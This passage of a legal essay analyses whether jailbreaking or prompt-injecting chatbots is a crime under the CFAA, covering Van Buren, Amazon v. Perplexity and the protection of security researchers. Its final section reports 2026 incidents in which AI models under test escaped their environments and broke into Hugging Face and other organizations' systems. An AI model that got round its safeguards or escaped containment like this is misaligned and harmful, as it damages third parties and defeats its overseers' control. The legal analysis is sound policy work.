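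Breach notification laws, for example, generally apply when an outsider has accessed or acquired personal information. If attackers take a payroll company offline for a week without seeing any of its files, thousands of people may go unpaid, but the company may have no breach to report. It might have to notify all of them if it lost a laptop containing their personal information.

Kilovaty proposes combining regulation with market-based measures to reduce the risks that current law does not cover. Regulation could, for instance, require essential services to keep and test backups, and insurers could charge less to customers who do.

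His claim of neglect is hard to reconcile with criminal law. The CFAA defines "damage" to include impairing the availability of data or a system. Many state statutes also cover denial of service directly. Georgia, Indiana, Missouri, Nevada and several other states make it an offense to deny authorized users access or service, according to a comparison of state laws published by the Maryland General Assembly.

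The gap is clearer in civil law. Lawyers and industry specialists told Bloomberg Law in 2022 that businesses knocked offline had few legal ways to recover their losses (*Holiday DDoS Cyberattacks Can Hurt E-Commerce, Lack Legal Remedy*). A criminal statute does little for a shop that loses a day's sales to an attacker nobody can identify. Kilovaty's argument is therefore more convincing about what organizations should do to stay online, and who should pay when they fail, than about whether attacking them is already a crime.

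## Whether manipulating an AI system is a computer crime: work from 2024 to 2026

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT try to stop them from explaining how to build a bomb or writing malicious code, and some users try to get past those restrictions. In *Hacking Generative AI*, Kilovaty (2025) argues that getting past them can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which he had criticized in *Freedom to Hack* for threatening security researchers. He had a draft of *Hacking Generative AI* by March 1, 2024. In May 2024, Lawfare published his essay *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024), which explains to general readers how he would apply the CFAA to this practice.

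Kilovaty calls the practice "prompt injection". Many security writers use that term only for instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and call what he describes "jailbreaking". In the cases he describes, the person who writes the prompt also uses the system and reads the answer, which makes the legal analysis simpler.

### The elements of the offense

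Kilovaty relies on section 1030(a)(2) of the act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or in excess of it, and thereby obtain information from a "protected computer".

The last element is the easiest to prove, because a chatbot's servers would count as protected computers. Courts treat practically any computer connected to the internet as protected, according to Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a paper that addressed the same question a few months after Kilovaty's draft.

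Intent should not be much harder to prove. Kilovaty accepts that an ordinary user may sometimes get forbidden output by accident, but he thinks the wording of some prompts reveals the user's purpose. Courts ask whether the access was the person's "conscious objective" and generally don't require a wish to do harm, so good motives don't protect security researchers.

Whether the user has obtained information is less certain than Kilovaty suggests. He says it makes little difference whether the information was already stored or the system generated it on the spot. Courts read "obtain" broadly, and merely looking at data is probably enough. But the act defines exceeding authorized access as obtaining or altering information "in the computer" that the user is not entitled to. A customer file is in the computer before anyone asks for it, whereas a paragraph that a model composes in reply to a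 prompt is not, at least in any form that a witness could identify.

A prosecutor could answer that the model already contained the knowledge, but AI companies might not welcome that argument. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) says of a similar argument in copyright law that companies would hurt themselves in pending lawsuits by admitting that their models store copyrighted material.

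### Gates in *Van Buren* and gates in a chatbot

Most of Kilovaty's argument concerns the remaining element, authorization. The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 in June 2021. Van Buren, a police officer, searched a police database to sell what he found to a buyer who was part of an FBI sting. Although he was allowed to use the database only for police work, the Court reversed his conviction. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of the case, people who may use a computer exceed their authorized access when they take information from a part of it that is closed to them, such as a folder or database. Looking in a permitted area for a bad reason is not enough.

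Justice Amy Coney Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, meaning that a person either can or cannot get into a system or an area within it. Before the decision, companies had used the act to sue people who merely broke a website's terms of service.

Kilovaty takes the test to be whether a technical barrier blocks the user. He argues that every generative AI system has code that separates permitted content from forbidden content. He treats that code as a gate, so a user who knowingly gets around it has gone where the developer did not allow.

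Barrett's opinion for the Supreme Court left open whether a contract or policy could close a gate, or only a technological barrier could, as the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* reported. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found this odd because most of the opinion seemed to EFF to require someone to defeat a technical limit. Allowing contracts to count would make Kilovaty's argument easier, since a developer could forbid the practice in its terms of use. It would also bring back the lawsuits over terms of service.

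Another footnote in the opinion points toward a narrower test. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime whose work Barrett cited five times, wrote in Lawfare that the test might depend on authentication, such as a password requirement. Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, had already proposed a similar rule, under which access is unauthorized if the owner requires authentication and the person gaining access is neither the authenticated user nor that user's agent. Subscribers who log in to a chatbot with their own passwords satisfy this rule whatever they type afterwards.

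Kilovaty nevertheless draws on Kerr to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. Programs send requests to many databases in SQL (structured query language), and an SQL injection makes a database reveal, change or delete records that the attacker has no right to access. Kerr considers such attacks "unauthorized and illegal". Kilovaty argues that prompt injection should be treated the same way because it also makes a system do something that its code normally prevents.

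Security writers often mention the resemblance, but the analogy works much better when a prompt brings out something confidential, such as private training data or the developer's own hidden instructions, than when a chatbot writes out instructions for a bomb. A database that leaks medical records already held them, under rules about who could see them, whereas the chatbot probably has no such record, and no other customer was entitled to it. Kilovaty expects the coming cases to involve mostly dangerous content, where his best analogy is weaker.

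He is more cautious about another of Kerr's distinctions, under which bypassing code is a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump". Kilovaty admits that this is difficult to apply to generative AI, because nobody has said how good a restriction must be to count as a barrier, and outsiders may never be able to extract the code and understand it.

Kilovaty describes the restrictions as "hard-coded", but much of what restricts a chatbot is nothing like a password check. In a typical system, as Albert and colleagues describe it, one filter screens the user's input, the developer adds instructions to the model in plain English, and another filter screens the output. Training also makes models inclined to refuse some requests. A filter that blocks a message is at least something like a gate, but an inclination that varies with the wording of the request is hard to describe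 as a gate that is either up or down.

### Without authorization or beyond it

In the essay, Kilovaty mostly calls prompt injection access "without authorization", while in the article's abstract he calls it access "in excess of authorization". He may only have wanted a simpler phrase for general readers, but a prosecutor would have to choose between the two. On the reading of the act that Barrett adopted and SCOTUSblog summarized, the first phrase covers outsiders who are not allowed to use the computer at all. The second covers people who are allowed to use the computer but obtain information from parts of it that are off limits to them.

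Albert and colleagues think an outsider who gets into a private AI system with no right to use it and extracts information is clearly liable. Most people who manipulate chatbots are insiders, because they have accounts or use a service open to the public, so a prosecutor would have to identify the closed area they reached.

Albert and colleagues say that Kilovaty mentions this requirement in his draft but does not analyze it. They find support in *Van Buren* for two readings of it. Some passages suggest that a person must enter another part of the system. On that reading, a user who types into the ordinary prompt box and reads the ordinary reply has not entered anything new. They compare this user to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Other passages suggest that it is enough to obtain information from an off-limits area, even through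 a permitted one. In that case, getting around a simple safety filter might be a crime.

They also compare the thief at the door to social engineering, which they say the CFAA seldom covers. Kilovaty had taken a very different view of deception in 2018, when he equated misleading Facebook's users with breaking into its systems. He has consistently thought that gaining access by deception can be as bad as breaking in, but a court would have to decide whether Congress thought so too.

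Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive. They add that treating a model as one large database, with no separate areas, would widen liability. It seems at least as likely that this would narrow it, because a logged-in user would have no off-limits area to enter.

The choice between the two phrases also affects charges under section 1030(a)(5)(B) and (C). These provisions punish people whose intrusion causes damage, but only if they had no authorization at all. If Kilovaty's abstract is right that the typical user exceeds authorization, neither provision applies to that user.

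Section 1030(a)(5)(A) avoids the problem of areas. It punishes anyone who knowingly sends a program, information, code or command and so intentionally damages a computer. Damage covers harm to integrity as well as availability, but courts mostly agree that disclosing information does not count. A prompt that only elicits bomb-making instructions would therefore fall outside this offense, while one that put the service out of action for other customers would probably fall within it. In *Pulte Homes*, a federal appeals court found damage where a labor union's campaign of calls and emails had hampered a company's ability to send and receive its own. Kilovaty, who had complained in *Availability's Law* that lawyers neglect harm to availability, does not discuss this provision in the essay.

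### Serious cases and security researchers

Kilovaty says that some manipulation of chatbots may be protected speech or legitimate security research, and he would limit prosecution to a small set of harmful and dangerous cases. But the CFAA offers few ways to distinguish those cases from the rest.

Obtaining information worth more than $5,000 is a felony rather than a misdemeanor, but Kilovaty points out that value is a poor measure of danger. A stolen customer list may be worth a great deal, while malicious code that anyone can manipulate a chatbot into writing may have no market price. He suggests that the law may need to distinguish dangerous information from other information.

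The gap is somewhat smaller than he suggests. The statute also makes the offense a felony if the person acts for financial gain or to further another crime or tort. A user who obtains malicious code to extort money could face a felony charge whatever the code is worth. Someone who obtains it to show off would face a misdemeanor, which seems about right.

He also suggests that courts or legislators may have to pay more attention to the user's state of mind and the content produced, such as malicious code, deepfake pornography or images of child sexual abuse, and less to the strength of the barrier. This is sensible, but it describes a different offense, because the CFAA punishes unauthorized access, which doesn't depend on what the files contain. Under a law against producing particular kinds of content, courts would not have to decide whether manipulating a chatbot counts as unauthorized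 access.

Even if prosecutors show restraint, an AI company can sue a researcher over a loss of as little as $5,000. Albert and colleagues give an example of how freely a company may use the word "hacking". When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI said in a 2024 court filing that the newspaper, which had been gathering evidence for a lawsuit, had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts.

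That March, twenty-three AI experts called for legal and technical protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and more than 350 others later signed a letter in support. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers gives them some reassurance, but the department can withdraw it at any time. Albert and colleagues would prefer Congress to narrow the statute. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still calls the act's application to attacks on AI a "significant open question".

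The First Amendment could also limit the CFAA, since most prompts are ordinary sentences. In 2008 Boston's transit authority used the CFAA to try to stop MIT students from giving a talk about how to ride the subway for free. The judge doubted that the law covered a talk to an audience, but the case settled without a written opinion. Albert and colleagues think a charge of damaging a computer with an English sentence would probably fail under the First Amendment. They concede that a court might treat a prompt as a command to a machine, which gets less protection.

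### Amazon's case against a shopping assistant

Kilovaty does not appear to have published anything more on AI since the article came out in 2025, and no court seems to have ruled on his theory. The closest decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), which concerns an AI agent that shops for people.

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional assistant that can browse and buy things. While the assistant works on Amazon's site, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. Amazon told Perplexity to stay off its site, but Perplexity continued. It also chose not to have the browser disclose when an AI agent was active, which would have allowed Amazon to block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.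 The appeals court vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026.

The judges decided the case on the question of access and did not rule on authorization. Following *Van Buren*, they took access to mean entering a computer system or a part of it. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the user was the one who entered, with the assistant's help. The assistant could not be the intruder because the act applies to "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or an organization, and the judges considered the assistant a tool.

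Kilovaty's theory doesn't have this problem. Someone who types a prompt into ChatGPT is plainly using OpenAI's computers, and the dispute is about what that person may do there. But the emphasis on entry fits the reading of *Van Buren* under which a user at the ordinary prompt box has not entered any new part of the system.

The rule of lenity is a bigger obstacle for him. When a criminal statute is truly ambiguous, courts read it in the defendant's favor, and the Ninth Circuit applied this rule even though Amazon's suit was civil. If Albert and colleagues are right that *Van Buren* supports two answers about areas, lenity favors the user. The judges were also wary of turning everyday conduct into a federal crime, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. An AI developer can also set terms of service and close the account of anyone who breaks them.

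The ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary injunction, and the judges left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the assistant closely enough to enter Amazon's computers itself. They distinguished an earlier decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the court had simply assumed access and held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after being told to stop. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, thought little of the injunction and had earlier called the decision granting it "shockingly poor". FindLaw (2026) reported that on August 18 Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon complains that website owners have lost some of their power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents".

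The decision could disadvantage victims of prompt injection in the narrower sense, where an attacker plants instructions that somebody else's AI agent reads. If the agent is only a tool and its user is treated as the one entering a computer, then the victim gains access without intending anything wrong, while the attacker may never touch the system. Albert and colleagues considered treating the deceived user as the attacker's instrument, but called this a novel theory that a court might reject. The Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* also finds a gap in the law here. Lawyers at Kilpatrick Townsend are more hopeful, and list computer access claims among the possible responses when customers, competitors or people representing themselves in court manipulate an AI tool.

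### AI models that entered other people's systems

In July 2026, two companies disclosed intrusions in which AI models had broken into other organizations' computers without anyone tricking them into it.

According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards turned off. The test environment's only link to the outside was through another company's software. On July 9 the models found a flaw in that software and reached the open internet, and two days later they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. They carried out about 17,000 actions in less than two days. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations, two of which had not noticed. It blamed a configuration error that left test environments connected to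 the internet.

In these cases, it is easy to tell whether access was authorized but hard to establish intent, whereas the reverse is true for Kilovaty's chatbot users. Hugging Face had not let the models in, and a person who knowingly did what the models did would have committed a crime, as Alston & Bird (2026) say. But the statute requires intentional access, and no one at OpenAI seems to have intended the models to enter Hugging Face.

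Cohen and colleagues think a company might still be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers reckless damage. Turning off a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to the outside could well be reckless. The weakness of this theory is that the access must still be intentional, even though the damage need only be reckless. A prosecutor would also have to show damage beyond the exposure of data.

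The precedents they cite don't fill the gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. The program did more harm than he expected, but he had meant it to spread. In a 2021 case against Porsche, the company had deliberately sent its cars the software update that caused the trouble. OpenAI, by contrast, had tried to confine its models, though imperfectly.

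The Ninth Circuit's view of an AI system as a tool does not settle the question either. The court attributed the shopping assistant's visits to the user who had asked for them. In a laboratory test, the user is the company, which had not asked for a visit to Hugging Face.

In an order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump had already told the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order does not change the definition of the crime, and it targets people who use AI to break into something else. A person who tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code and then attacks a company with it has committed ordinary hacking, which prosecutors can charge without any theory about gates inside the chatbot. They would need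 Kilovaty's theory to charge someone who gets the code but never uses it.
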